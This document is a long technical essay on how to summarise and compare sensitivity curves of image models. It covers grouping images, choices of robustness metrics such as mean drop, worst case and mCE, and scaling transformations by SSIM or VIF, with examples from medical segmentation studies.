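Plotting a separate curve for each group leaves fewer images per curve. Dividing 200 images into eight equal groups leaves 25 in each, which makes every confidence interval nearly three times as wide if the spread stays the same. The researcher also needs to know which group each image belongs to. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis, tried to sort photographs by skin tone using the colour of the pixels around each lesion. The researchers checked the images sorted as dark, found that many were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself, and dropped that analysis.

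Even correct labels may divide the images by the wrong variable. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that most photographs in one widely used collection show the two lightest skin types, too narrow a range for a good test of skin tone. Measures that included the contrast between lesion and skin varied much more, so contrast may be a more useful way to divide these images. A group's curve is also an average. According to *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), averages by skin type can hide lower accuracy for people whose tone is unusual within their group.

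### Letting the curves choose the groups

If nobody knows which groups to expect, the researcher can start from the curves. A simple way is to rank the images by sensitivity and compare the two ends of the list. Rodner and colleagues did this with faint random noise on bird photographs. The 100 most sensitive images had less varied colours than the 100 least sensitive, with an average hue entropy (a measure of colour variety) of 5.51 against 6.12. The network had been very confident about the sensitive images before the noise was added, so its confidence did not reveal their sensitivity.

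A trait associated with sensitivity to noise may not be associated with sensitivity to rotation. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) studied spatial changes and found that most of the fragile images were close to the boundary between two classes, where we would expect a network to be less confident. A list of the most and least sensitive images also gives no information about the images in between.

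*VINE* (Britton, 2019) uses all the ICE curves and clusters those with similar slopes. It then looks for a simple rule that describes each cluster, such as "temperature above 20 degrees", and merges clusters with similar rules. Its weaknesses are that the user has to choose the number of clusters, and that a cluster may have no good description because the clusters are formed before the rules are sought. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) reports a test of VINE on artificial data with five clusters. VINE merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes.

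Herbinger and colleagues therefore search for the rule and the group together. Applied to sensitivity curves, their method would work like this:

1. Subtract from each curve its own mean over all settings. This removes the image effect aᵢ, so that images differ only in the interaction cᵢⱼ.
2. Take a feature of the images, such as slice position, and a cut-off that divides them into two groups.
3. In each group, add up the squared distances between the curves and the group's average curve, then add the two totals.
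4. Repeat this for every feature and cut-off, and keep the division with the smallest total.
5. Divide the resulting groups again in the same way until further cuts bring little improvement.

The result is a regional effect plot, with one average curve for each group and the rule that defines that group. With many images like A and B, splitting them by the direction of the patient's tilt would reduce the interaction from 0.16 to 0.

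On artificial data with two known causes of interaction, the method found both and removed 97.5% of the disagreement between curves. On real data about 891 Titanic passengers, it removed only 64% of the disagreement about how age affected a model's predicted chance of survival, but the groups it found still made sense. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance fell steeply from birth to age 20 to 30, while for women with expensive tickets it was high at every age.

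The method is hard to apply to images mainly because it needs a table of features, and a picture doesn't come with one. File headers may provide the scanner and slice position, and software can compute brightness or contrast, but the method can't find a cause that is missing from the table. Decision trees like this one are also known to be unstable, so a slightly different sample may yield different groups. With many features to try, some cut will seem to help by chance, so the researcher should check the chosen cut on images not used in the search. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that the method finds separate groups for each feature under study. The best groups for rotation may therefore differ from those for brightness, which makes a report on many transformations hard to read.

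Splitting the data into more groups does not always help. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes software for tabular models that splits the data only when this helps to reproduce the model's predictions. For a model of bicycle rentals, one curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the predictions, and a few splits raised this to 90.2%. A single curve was enough for the year, but the hour of the day needed separate curves for working days, with two commuting peaks, and days off, with one peak.

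### When one curve is enough

An average curve describes the individual images well when their curves have the same shape and differ only in height, as in the third row of the table. Goldstein and colleagues identify this as the case without interaction. The interaction variance divided by the sum of the setting and interaction variances measures how far a batch is from this case. This ratio is the share of the change within images that the average curve fails to reproduce. It is 0 for curves of the same shape, 1 for A and B, and 0.45 for the ten images that fail at different angles.

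The ratio can be low even when a few images fail completely. If 98 images fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and two fall from 0.9 to 0, the ratio is only 0.07. The share of failures is therefore worth plotting even when the ratio is low.

The average is the right answer to some questions, whatever the shapes of the individual curves. Suppose a hospital wants to budget for correcting outlines, and the time needed is proportional to 1 minus the Dice score. If half its images are like A and half like B, an average of 0.5 predicts the total workload correctly. The same average would mislead a doctor who wants to know how far a particular patient's scan can tilt before the outline becomes unreliable.

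Showing a few real images can serve that doctor better, but picking them at random works poorly. In a test of *SERA-Net*, a network that classifies brain scans, the researchers reported averages for the whole test set and also tried fifteen alterations on one random image from each of four classes. The network passed nearly all the tests on three images but did badly on the fourth, which showed a glioma, a type of brain tumour. Gliomas were a known weakness of the network, but one image can't show how it would do on another glioma. Britton makes the same objection to explaining ten random cases out of 100,000. If 5% of images fail at some setting, ten random images have a 60% chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

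Representative cases work better when the researcher chooses them after running the whole batch. For each group of similar curves, the researcher can report the group's share of the images and show its medoid, the image whose curve has the smallest total distance to the others. The medoid is always a real image that someone can inspect. For the ten images that fail at different angles, the medoid's curve would drop suddenly at about 25 or 30 degrees, while the average curve slopes gently. For a large batch made up of images like A and B, two curves labelled "50% of images" would show how each half responds, which the flat average does not.

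## Numbers that summarise a sensitivity curve

There are at least eight ways to reduce a sensitivity curve to a single number, and the choice can change which of two models is rated more sensitive.

Let S(θ) be the curve to summarise, either one image's curve or an average curve. Suppose a researcher has measured it at the neutral setting θ₀ and at K stronger settings, θ₁ to θ_K.

### Eight measures and two models

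The simplest measure is the mean score:

mean score = ( S(θ₀) + S(θ₁) + … + S(θ_K) ) / (K + 1).

A close relative is the area under the curve. If straight lines join the measured points, each pair of neighbouring settings adds a strip with the area

(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) × ( S(θₖ) + S(θₖ₊₁) ) / 2.

Dividing the total area of the strips by the width of the range, θ_K − θ₀, gives a number on the same scale as the score. Uneven spacing between settings distorts the mean score but not the area.

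Both numbers describe how good the output is. The absolute drop describes what the transformation costs:

D(θ) = S(θ₀) − S(θ).

The mean drop is the average of D over the K transformed settings. Some studies report the drop at one setting only. For example, *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. Turning three of twelve photos sideways lowered accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.36 for one model and by 0.03 for the most robust model.

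The relative drop is D(θ) / S(θ₀), the share of the original score that the model loses.

The tolerance width is the length of the unbroken range around the neutral setting in which S(θ) stays at or above a threshold t. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) similarly measures classifiers by the size of the smallest transformation that changes the label, averaged over images.

Two measures describe how fast the score falls. The steepest slope is the largest value of

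| S(θₖ₊₁) − S(θₖ) | / (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)

along the curve, and the slope at the neutral setting is ( S(θ₀) − S(θ₁) ) / (θ₁ − θ₀). The last measure is the worst score, the minimum of S(θ) over all settings.

Suppose two models have these scores after a rotation:

| Angle | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

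The next table applies the measures to the full range and then to the first 20 degrees.

| Measure | A, 0 to 40° | B, 0 to 40° | A, 0 to 20° | B, 0 to 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.686 | 0.726 | 0.877 | 0.777 |
| Area divided by range | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.778 |
| Mean drop | 0.268 | 0.093 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Mean relative drop | 0.297 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Width of range above 0.8 | 22° | 0° | 20° | 0° |
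| Steepest slope, per degree | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Slope at neutral, per degree | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Worst score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Over the full range, B has the better mean score, mean drop, relative drop and worst score, while A stays above 0.8 over a wider range of angles. Over the first 20 degrees, the mean drops are equal, and A has the better mean score and worst score. A also has the better relative drop there, because it loses the same amount from a higher starting score.

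When summarising many images, the width and the slopes generally depend on whether the researcher averages the curves first or computes the measure for each image and then averages the results. The mean score and the mean drop are the same either way. In the earlier case of ten images that fail at different angles, each image's score falls by 0.18 per degree at its steepest, but the average curve falls by only 0.018 per degree.

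### The range and the threshold

In this example, the comparison by area depends heavily on where the test ends. A is ahead until the curves cross at 25 degrees, and it stays ahead in total area until about 38.7 degrees. Extending the test from 38 to 40 degrees therefore changes the better result from A to B.

This also happens with real benchmarks. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the area under classifiers' accuracy curves across the full range of visible change, from the original picture to one with no visual information left. They compared the results with those from ImageNet-C, a widely used set of photographs corrupted at five fixed strengths per corruption. For Gaussian noise, those strengths left the milder half of the range almost untested. A network called SIN was more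 accurate than its variant SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but had a smaller area over the full range.

They also found that some curves cross. Under uniform noise, the larger version of a vision transformer did better than the smaller one over the first 80% of the range, but then its accuracy fell rapidly to well below the smaller version's.

The range should therefore match the intended use. If patients rarely lie at an angle of more than 20 degrees, the scores at 40 degrees have little bearing on a hospital's results. Even within a sensible range, the plain mean treats every angle as equally common. A researcher who knows how often each angle occurs can use those frequencies as weights. With weights of 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2% for the five angles, A scores 0.846 and B scores 0.772, though B has the higher unweighted mean. Shen and colleagues use equal weights but note that a user in the Arctic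 might give more weight to heavy snow.

The choice of threshold affects the tolerance width as much as the choice of range affects the area. If straight lines join the measured points, A's score stays above 0.75 for 24 degrees and B's for 20. At a threshold of 0.70, the widths are 26 degrees for A and 30 for B. The order changes at 0.725, the score at which the curves cross. At a threshold of 0.5, the researcher can only report that B's width is at least 40 degrees, because B's score is still 0.60 when the test ends.

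A threshold can also be set relative to each model's original score. If a model may lose no more than a tenth of that score, the limit is 0.81 for A and 0.72 for B, and the widths are 21.6 and 26 degrees. B then tolerates more rotation than A, though its outlines at 26 degrees are worse than A's at 21.6. A relative threshold is useful for comparing how much rotation changes each model's performance, but an absolute one is better if the outlines must reach a certain quality.

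Research on adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image to cause an error, has the same difficulty. Many benchmarks in that field report how often attacks succeed at one fixed strength. *RoBIC* (2021) argues that this strength is arbitrary and that the result depends on the model's error rate on unaltered images. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of strength can heavily bias the ranking of classifiers, and recommends comparing whole curves instead. Comparing whole curves is a good idea when two curves cross. When one curve lies above the other everywhere, the drop and the slopes can still rank the lower one first, but the mean score, the area, the worst score and the width at any absolute threshold can't.

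### Small drops from a low start

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical models, uses the mean drop as its main measure. It includes 40 kinds of image corruption. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and rotation, and 28 imitate faults of particular imaging methods, such as metal streaks in CT. Each has up to five levels of severity, based on how closely the altered image resembles the original.

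Part of the test covered segmentation. The group fine-tuned two medical versions of the Segment Anything Model, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, in several ways on five tasks. They scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area that the two regions cover. It ranks outlines in the same order as the Dice score but is lower for imperfect ones, so a Dice score of 0.90 corresponds to an IoU of 0.82. If P is a set of corruptions and M the score, the mean drop at severity level v is

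Δ(v) = (1 / |P|) × Σ ( M_clean − M(p, v) ),

where the sum runs over the corruptions p in P.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights gave the smallest mean drop, 0.025. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, gave the largest, 0.048. Its drop grew from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity. The mean drop also differed by image type, at 0.019 for brain MRI and 0.050 for pictures of the bowel. Nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical imaging, so a test with only general corruptions could miss much of the risk.

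The group also tested models that answer questions about medical images. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points under corruption. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about an eighth of that, which left it well ahead of Gemini on corrupted images.

In that comparison, the model with the smaller drop also did better on corrupted images, but in some of the segmentation results it did worse. For example, SAM-Med2D was tested on outlining the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve. Under general corruptions, it lost 0.001 from a clean IoU of 0.713 with LoRA, and 0.002 from 0.899 with full fine-tuning. LoRA ranks slightly better by mean drop, even though its outlines of corrupted images scored about 0.71 and those of the fully fine-tuned model about 0.90.

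A difference of 0.001 is too small to matter, but larger differences show the same pattern. With MedSAM, LoRA had a smaller drop under general corruptions than full fine-tuning on three of the five tasks. For brain tumours, the drop was 0.014 with LoRA and 0.022 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning still gave better outlines after corruption on all three tasks, scoring 0.856 for brain tumours against 0.748 for LoRA.

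The optic cup result also depends on which corruptions are averaged. Under the medical corruptions, SAM-Med2D lost 0.056 with LoRA and 0.007 with full fine-tuning.

A model that performs very poorly on clean images can show almost no drop on degraded ones. In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MedSAM by marking points on the structure to outline, though its developers had trained it with boxes drawn around the structure. Its average Dice score was 0.200 on clean images and 0.201 on degraded ones. The original Segment Anything Model fell from 0.621 to 0.613, so it was less robust than MedSAM by mean drop.

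Drops can also be negative. Li and colleagues' own model scored 0.620 on clean images and 0.719 on degraded ones, probably because they had trained it to produce correct masks only for degraded images. Its score changed far more than the original model's, but its drop of −0.099 would count as an excellent result if lower is better. To measure how strongly quality depends on a transformation, a researcher should average the size of the change, | S(θ₀) − S(θ) |, so that gains and losses can't cancel.

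Dividing by the clean score does not solve the problem of a low starting score. On the optic cup task, the relative drop is 0.14% for LoRA and 0.22% for full fine-tuning, the same order as before dividing. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, defines relative robustness as 1 minus the relative drop and describes it as independent of absolute performance. But it also reports that more accurate models tended to have higher relative robustness. More accurate models may really lose a smaller share of their accuracy, but then the measure is not as independent of accuracy as the description suggests.

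The relative drop also assumes that a model that can no longer use the image will score zero. In a multiple-choice test, it can still guess or use clues in the question. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) therefore divides the drop by the accuracy that a model gains from seeing the image. On a hard test, the model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of the questions correctly, only 7.1 points more than without any images. Its largest drop was 7.4 points, which is 23% of its accuracy but 104% of what the images had contributed, so it did slightly worse with the transformed images than with none.

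Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, a test of models that read charts, object that equal drops from different starting scores count as equally robust. They combine relative and absolute performance in one formula and average it over the levels of severity:

R = 1 − ( 1 − S(θ) ) / ( ( S(θ) / S(θ₀) )² + 1 / S(θ₀) ).

The formula for R doesn't match the paper's description, which says that R is 1 when a model loses nothing and 0 when it fails completely. If S(θ) is 0, R equals 1 − S(θ₀), so a model that falls from 0.9 to 0 gets 0.1 and one that falls from 0.4 to 0 gets 0.6. A model that stays at 0.8 throughout gets 0.91 rather than 1. The formula reproduces the paper's published result for LLaVA-OneVision, so it isn't a misprint. Among models that fail completely, it gives higher scores to those that were worse to begin with, which is close to the fault it was meant to correct.

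A simpler solution is to report the starting score too. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) specifies three numbers to report: performance on clean images, mean performance on corrupted images, and the second divided by the first. It ranks models by the mean on corrupted images. With all three, a reader can tell whether a model improved because it became better in general or because it now loses a smaller share of its performance when images are corrupted.

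### Sudden collapse

A mean can also hide how the score falls. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, tested two small networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans from a simulator. They applied eight kinds of degradation at five levels of severity. With added noise, the Dice scores for the whole tumour were:

| Noise level | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
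| U-Net | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.951 | 0.323 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Attention U-Net | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.486 | 0.193 | 0.089 |

Under noise, the Attention U-Net's score fell by only 0.004 over the first two levels, then by half of the scale in a single step. Its mean score over the five noise levels was 0.55, but it did not score 0.55 at any of them. At level 3, motion blur and missing image patches were less harmful, with scores of 0.962 and 0.900, but a strong change in contrast lowered the score to 0.241.

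The slope at the neutral setting does not predict the collapse. It is 0.001 per level, while the steepest slope is 0.500. Models A and B in the example also have the same neutral slope, although A later falls much further.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) measures robustness by the slope of accuracy against noise, assuming that the curve is nearly straight over the tested range. The paper cites earlier studies that found roughly linear losses, so the assumption may hold for many classifiers. It fails badly for the Attention U-Net. The best straight line through the network's six scores falls by 0.21 per level. That line gives a Dice score of 1.15 without noise, above the maximum possible score of 1, and 0.73 at level 2, where the network scored 0.986.

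For rotations, the neutral slope has a further weakness. The curve usually extends to both sides, and if it has a smooth peak at 0 degrees, its slope there is zero however narrow the peak is. A slope other than zero means only that the model does better when the image turns one way. To measure how sharp the peak is, a researcher can use the curvature,

( 2 S(0) − S(h) − S(−h) ) / h²,

where h is a small angle. Small steps make both measures vulnerable to random error, though. If two neighbouring scores each have an independent standard error of 0.01, the slope between them has a standard error of 0.0014 per degree for a step of 10 degrees, and 0.014 for a step of 1 degree. The steepest slope is the largest of many such estimates, so random error tends to make it too high.

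The tolerance width is most informative when a curve drops sharply, because it then depends little on the chosen threshold. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal cite Dice scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.86 as the minimum for planning radiotherapy. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.86 shortens the Attention U-Net's tolerated range only from about 2.5 noise levels to 2.3, because its curve is steep there. The same change shortens model A's range from 24 degrees to 17.

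However, the edge's location is only approximate, because the study included no levels between 2 and 3. Simulated scans also have cleaner contrast and less varied anatomy than real ones, so the collapse may occur at a different noise level on hospital scans.

Part of it may also come from the choice of slices. About half of the slices in the collection contain no tumour, and on such a slice a single wrongly marked pixel can lower the Dice score to 0. In another test at level 3, the authors averaged 30 randomly varied runs of the Attention U-Net and got a Dice score of 0.911 instead of 0.486. They credit the averaging, but some of the gain could come from the change of sample, because the 0.911 was measured on 120 slices that all contained tumours and the 0.486 on all 400 test slices.

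### The average case and the worst case

For an average curve, the lowest point is the setting that is worst for the images as a group. Each image can have a different worst setting, so a stricter measure takes the minimum for each image first:

W = ( min s(x₁, θ) + min s(x₂, θ) + … + min s(xₙ, θ) ) / n,

where each minimum is over all settings θ. W can never be higher than the lowest point of the average curve, because no image scores less at the shared worst setting than at its own. For the two images that swap scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average curve never falls below 0.5, but W is 0.1.

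Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) made the classic comparison of average and worst cases in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. For the average case, they chose the rotation and shift at random. For the worst case, they tried every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got all 775 versions right. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after three kinds of training.

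| Training | Unchanged images | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| With the worst of 10 random transformations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training with random rotations and shifts raised average accuracy by 5.2 points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5. It also lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 10 points, so the network did better on transformed photographs than on the originals. Training on the hardest of ten random versions improved both the average and the worst case without this loss. It beat random training by 4.6 points on average and by 20 points in the worst case, so a researcher who measured only the average would have missed the larger gain.

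The gap between the two cases is large because most images fail at only a few settings. Engstrom and colleagues also found that an image often fails at angles that are not next to each other. A photograph might be classified correctly at 10 and 14 degrees but not at 12. A coarse test can therefore skip the first failure and overestimate the tolerance width.

A measured worst case also depends on how thorough the search is. With the standard network, trying ten random transformations per image reduced accuracy to 47.8%. A search that followed the gradient of the network's error, a standard method for finding tiny pixel changes that fool a network, reduced it only to 63.1%. Trying the whole grid reduced it to 31.4%, and a finer grid could have found more failures.

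Later work shows that the gap remains in newer networks, even for tiny shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) moved images by up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels that left one edge reappearing at the opposite one. A standard transformer classified 82.0% of the original images correctly, but only 70.9% correctly at all 169 positions. They redesigned the network to respond less to shifts. The new version was slightly less accurate on the original images, at 81.8%, but it classified 81.3% correctly at all positions, over 10 points more than the standard one.

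The worst case can only get worse as a test adds settings, which makes it hard to compare across studies. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports how often shifting an image left the label from DINOv2, a large vision model, unchanged. As the shift size rose from 1 pixel to 9, the share of images with unchanged labels fell from 97.6% to 95.9% for a random shift, but from 93.5% to 84.2% for the worst shift.

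Saxena and colleagues report the milder kind of worst case, the largest fall in a model's overall accuracy across 133 combinations of corruption and severity. Among nine models on a test of visual understanding, Molmo2-8B had the third-lowest average loss but the largest worst-case drop, 33.9 points. They also count how often a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Molmo2-8B did so in only about 6 of the 133 combinations, so its largest loss was unusual. Users who can rule out those few conditions have little reason to worry about them, but others may prefer a model with a higher average loss and a smaller worst-case drop.

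A compromise between the average and the worst score is a quantile, such as the score that a model reaches or exceeds over 90% of the range. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make a similar compromise in training. They aim for robustness to most perturbations, because training against the worst one can be too conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy. If all angles from 0 to 40 degrees are equally likely, the 90% score is 0.36 for model A and 0.64 for model B, compared with worst scores of 0.20 and 0.60. If angles above 30 degrees make up only 2% of scans, as in the weighted example, A's 90% score is at least 0.60. Both measures require a decision about which settings to include, but the quantile also requires an estimate of how common each one is.

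## Putting different transformations on one scale

Suppose a model's Dice score falls by 0.005 for each degree of rotation and by 0.2 for each doubling of brightness. The number for rotation is much smaller, but if the researcher measures the angle in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), it becomes 0.29 and is the larger of the two, even though the model hasn't changed. Rotation and brightness have no common unit, so anyone who averages over both has to decide which angle counts as equal to which change in brightness.

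The mean drop has no units of angle or brightness, but choosing the test ranges still requires deciding how much rotation is comparable to a given change in brightness. A test with rotations up to 40 degrees and brightness changes up to 10% will make most models look more sensitive to rotation.

### Dividing by a baseline model's error

The best-known solution comes from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built this test from 15 types of corruption. Its five levels of severity are not equally hard across types, since fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They therefore divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(c, v) is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at level v, its corruption error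 is

CE(c) = ( E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5) ) / ( E_AlexNet(c, 1) + … + E_AlexNet(c, 5) ).

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7.

The division also gives the corruptions different weights. AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of the images when their brightness changed and 92.3% under impulse noise, which scatters random coloured specks over the picture. If a new model's error rate falls by one percentage point, its corruption error falls by 1.77 points for brightness but by 1.08 for impulse noise. Brightness thus counts 1.6 times as much, only because AlexNet made fewer errors on it.

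The choice of baseline can change which model has the better average, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that dividing by a fixed model's errors doesn't change the order of models on any individual corruption, but it can change the order of their averages. Suppose model C gets 60% of images wrong under impulse noise and 30% under altered brightness, while model D gets 50% and 38% wrong. With a baseline that is always wrong, C averages 45 and D averages 44, so D is better. With AlexNet's errors as the baseline, the averages are 59.1 and 60.7, so C is better.

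Studies now use many baselines. *RECAP* (2026) still uses AlexNet, for handwritten digits, but *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* uses a ResNet18, and *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test with Tamil handwriting, uses VGG16-BN. *From Code to Field* (2025), on diseases of mango leaves, uses ResNet101 because it was the least accurate of the tested networks on clean images. Because the baselines differ, mCE scores can't be compared across these studies. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, reduces this problem by also reporting the plain error on corrupted images and how much it exceeds the model's own error on clean images.

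Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

relative CE(c) = Σ ( E(c, v) − E_clean ) / Σ ( E_AlexNet(c, v) − E_AlexNet,clean ),

where both sums run over the five levels. It can disagree with the mCE for the reasons that make drops and scores disagree. ResNet-50 has a better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9).

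The weights are more uneven here, because AlexNet's error rose by only 13 points under brightness changes but by 49 under impulse noise. The error of SqueezeNet, a small network, rose by about 56 points under impulse noise and 39 under JPEG compression. Its relative errors are 114 for the noise but 229 for JPEG, because AlexNet's error rose by only 17 points under JPEG. JPEG therefore adds twice as much as impulse noise to SqueezeNet's average, although it did less harm.

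ImageNet-P measures how often a model's label flips between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing image, whether or not the label is correct. AlexNet's label flipped in 13.1% of the steps for rotation and 4.9% for brightness. ResNet-50's label flipped in about 6.8% of the rotation steps and 3.0% of the brightness steps, so by raw rate it looks more sensitive to rotation. As a share of AlexNet's rates, these are 52% for rotation and 62% for brightness, which makes it look more sensitive to brightness. The shares show that ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet less for brightness than for rotation. The raw rates depend on how far the test's designers chose to turn or brighten the image per frame.

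### Averages that depend less on the baseline

A geometric mean removes the baseline's influence on the ranking. Instead of adding the n corruption errors, the researcher multiplies them and takes the nth root. When one compares two models by dividing their geometric means, the baseline's errors cancel, as *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) shows:

GM_C / GM_D = ( E_C(1)/E_D(1) × … × E_C(n)/E_D(n) )^(1/n).

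For models C and D this ratio is 0.973 with any baseline, so C is always slightly ahead. Fleming and Wallace recommended this mean for computer benchmarks in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), and *fev-bench* (2025) uses it to compare forecasting models.

The geometric mean treats equal ratios as equally important, so a model that halves its error on one corruption from 2% to 1% can double it on another from 40% to 80% and keep the same average. Errors near zero can dominate the result, so *fev-bench* limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. The geometric mean also doesn't work for relative corruption errors, because they can be negative.

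*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for sensor data, keeps the division but replaces the AlexNet-style reference with a predictor that always outputs the mean. The predictor's error is the same for every kind of sensor failure, so harder failures still look harder in the results. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so dividing by that error gives almost the same number as the plain mean.

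Some recent work does report the plain mean. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) gives accuracy on ImageNet-C without any division, 32.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 that scores 69.2% on clean images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) also use plain accuracy in *LAION-C*, and argue that ImageNet-C is out of date. Models trained on huge collections of web pictures have already seen plenty of noise, blur and JPEG damage, so a good score may only show familiarity with them. Their replacement has six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures.

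Without a baseline, the choice of levels matters even more. For each distortion, Li, Klein and colleagues raised the strength until either people or one vision transformer could do no better than guess, then chose four milder levels so that accuracy falls gradually. This ties the levels to accuracy, but where the transformer set the limit, the scale depends on that model's weaknesses, as the mCE depends on AlexNet's.

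### Equal loss of image similarity

Another approach is to measure how much each transformation changes the picture itself. Cui and colleagues did this for their medical test with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows at the same positions. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the value for a window is

SSIM = 2 μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²) × 2 σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²),

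where μ is the mean brightness of each version, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two. Identical images score 1. Level 1 in their test covers values from 0.90 to 0.98, and each further level is about 0.1 lower, down to 0.50 to 0.59 for level 5. For each type of transformation, a computer search tries settings, halving the remaining range each time, until the SSIM is in the right band.

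Setting levels by SSIM works reasonably well for brightness. Multiplying every pixel by k makes both SSIM factors equal to 2k / (1 + k²), so the SSIM is the square of that. Increasing the brightness by 10% gives an SSIM of 0.991, which is too small a change even for level 1. Halving the brightness gives 0.64, which is level 4.

Rotation keeps almost all the content of an image but moves it. If it shifts a region of soft stripes that repeat every 8 pixels sideways by one pixel, the region's brightness and variance stay the same, but the covariance between the original and rotated images falls to cos(45°), or 0.71, of the variance. The SSIM is therefore about 0.71, a level 3 change. Darkening the picture would have to remove 45% of its brightness to give the same SSIM.

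When an image turns by θ, a pixel at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2). In a 256 by 256 pixel image, a turn of half a degree moves the middle of an edge by 1.1 pixels, and a turn of 5 degrees moves it by 11. Fine texture near the edge can therefore lose most of its measured similarity at angles that few people would notice. A smooth image can turn further before it loses as much similarity, so the same level of rotation may mean different angles for different kinds of scan.

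A quarter turn is the extreme case, because it loses no content in a square image but usually gives a very low SSIM. In the first heart case study, a quarter turn changed a poor segmentation into a perfect one.

Undoing the rotation before comparing the two pictures would leave only rounding errors and cut-off corners to lower the SSIM. It would then stay high at almost every angle, so rotation might never reach the stronger levels. With or without this step, the levels of rotation don't match levels of blur or darkness. Cui and colleagues still calibrate rotation, scaling and shifts the same way as noise, and don't discuss the misalignment.

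Some transformations never reach the most severe level, so the search stops after a fixed number of attempts. An average at level 5 may therefore cover fewer types of transformation than one at level 1, or include some that are weaker than level 5, which would make averages at different levels hard to compare.

### Equal visible change

Shen and colleagues base their scale of visible change on visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original is still there in the altered picture. The estimate comes from a statistical model of images and human vision. The visible change is

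Δ = max( 0, 1 − VIF ),

from 0 for no loss to 1 when all the visual information is gone. In one of their examples, a trace of frost gives 0.005, while heavier frost gives 0.71 and 0.96.

Scaling by the result is better than scaling by the setting because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make an object easier to see, but the same setting can wash out a photograph that is already bright. Scaling by the setting would count both changes as equally strong, whereas Δ is calculated separately for each picture.

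To test a model, they alter random images with random settings, calculate Δ for each one and sort the results into 40 bins. They then fit a smooth curve s(Δ) that can only fall, starting at the model's accuracy on clean images. The result, which they call visually-continuous corruption robustness, is the area under this curve:

R = ∫₀¹ s(Δ) dΔ.

By their count, ImageNet-C covers a third of the range of visible change for motion blur and 44% for Gaussian noise, while their own images cover 97% and 87%. The gap for Gaussian noise reversed the order of SIN and SIN_IN_IN, and it also hid a difference between NoisyMix and its newer version. The two NoisyMix versions scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, although the newer one had a larger area over the full range.

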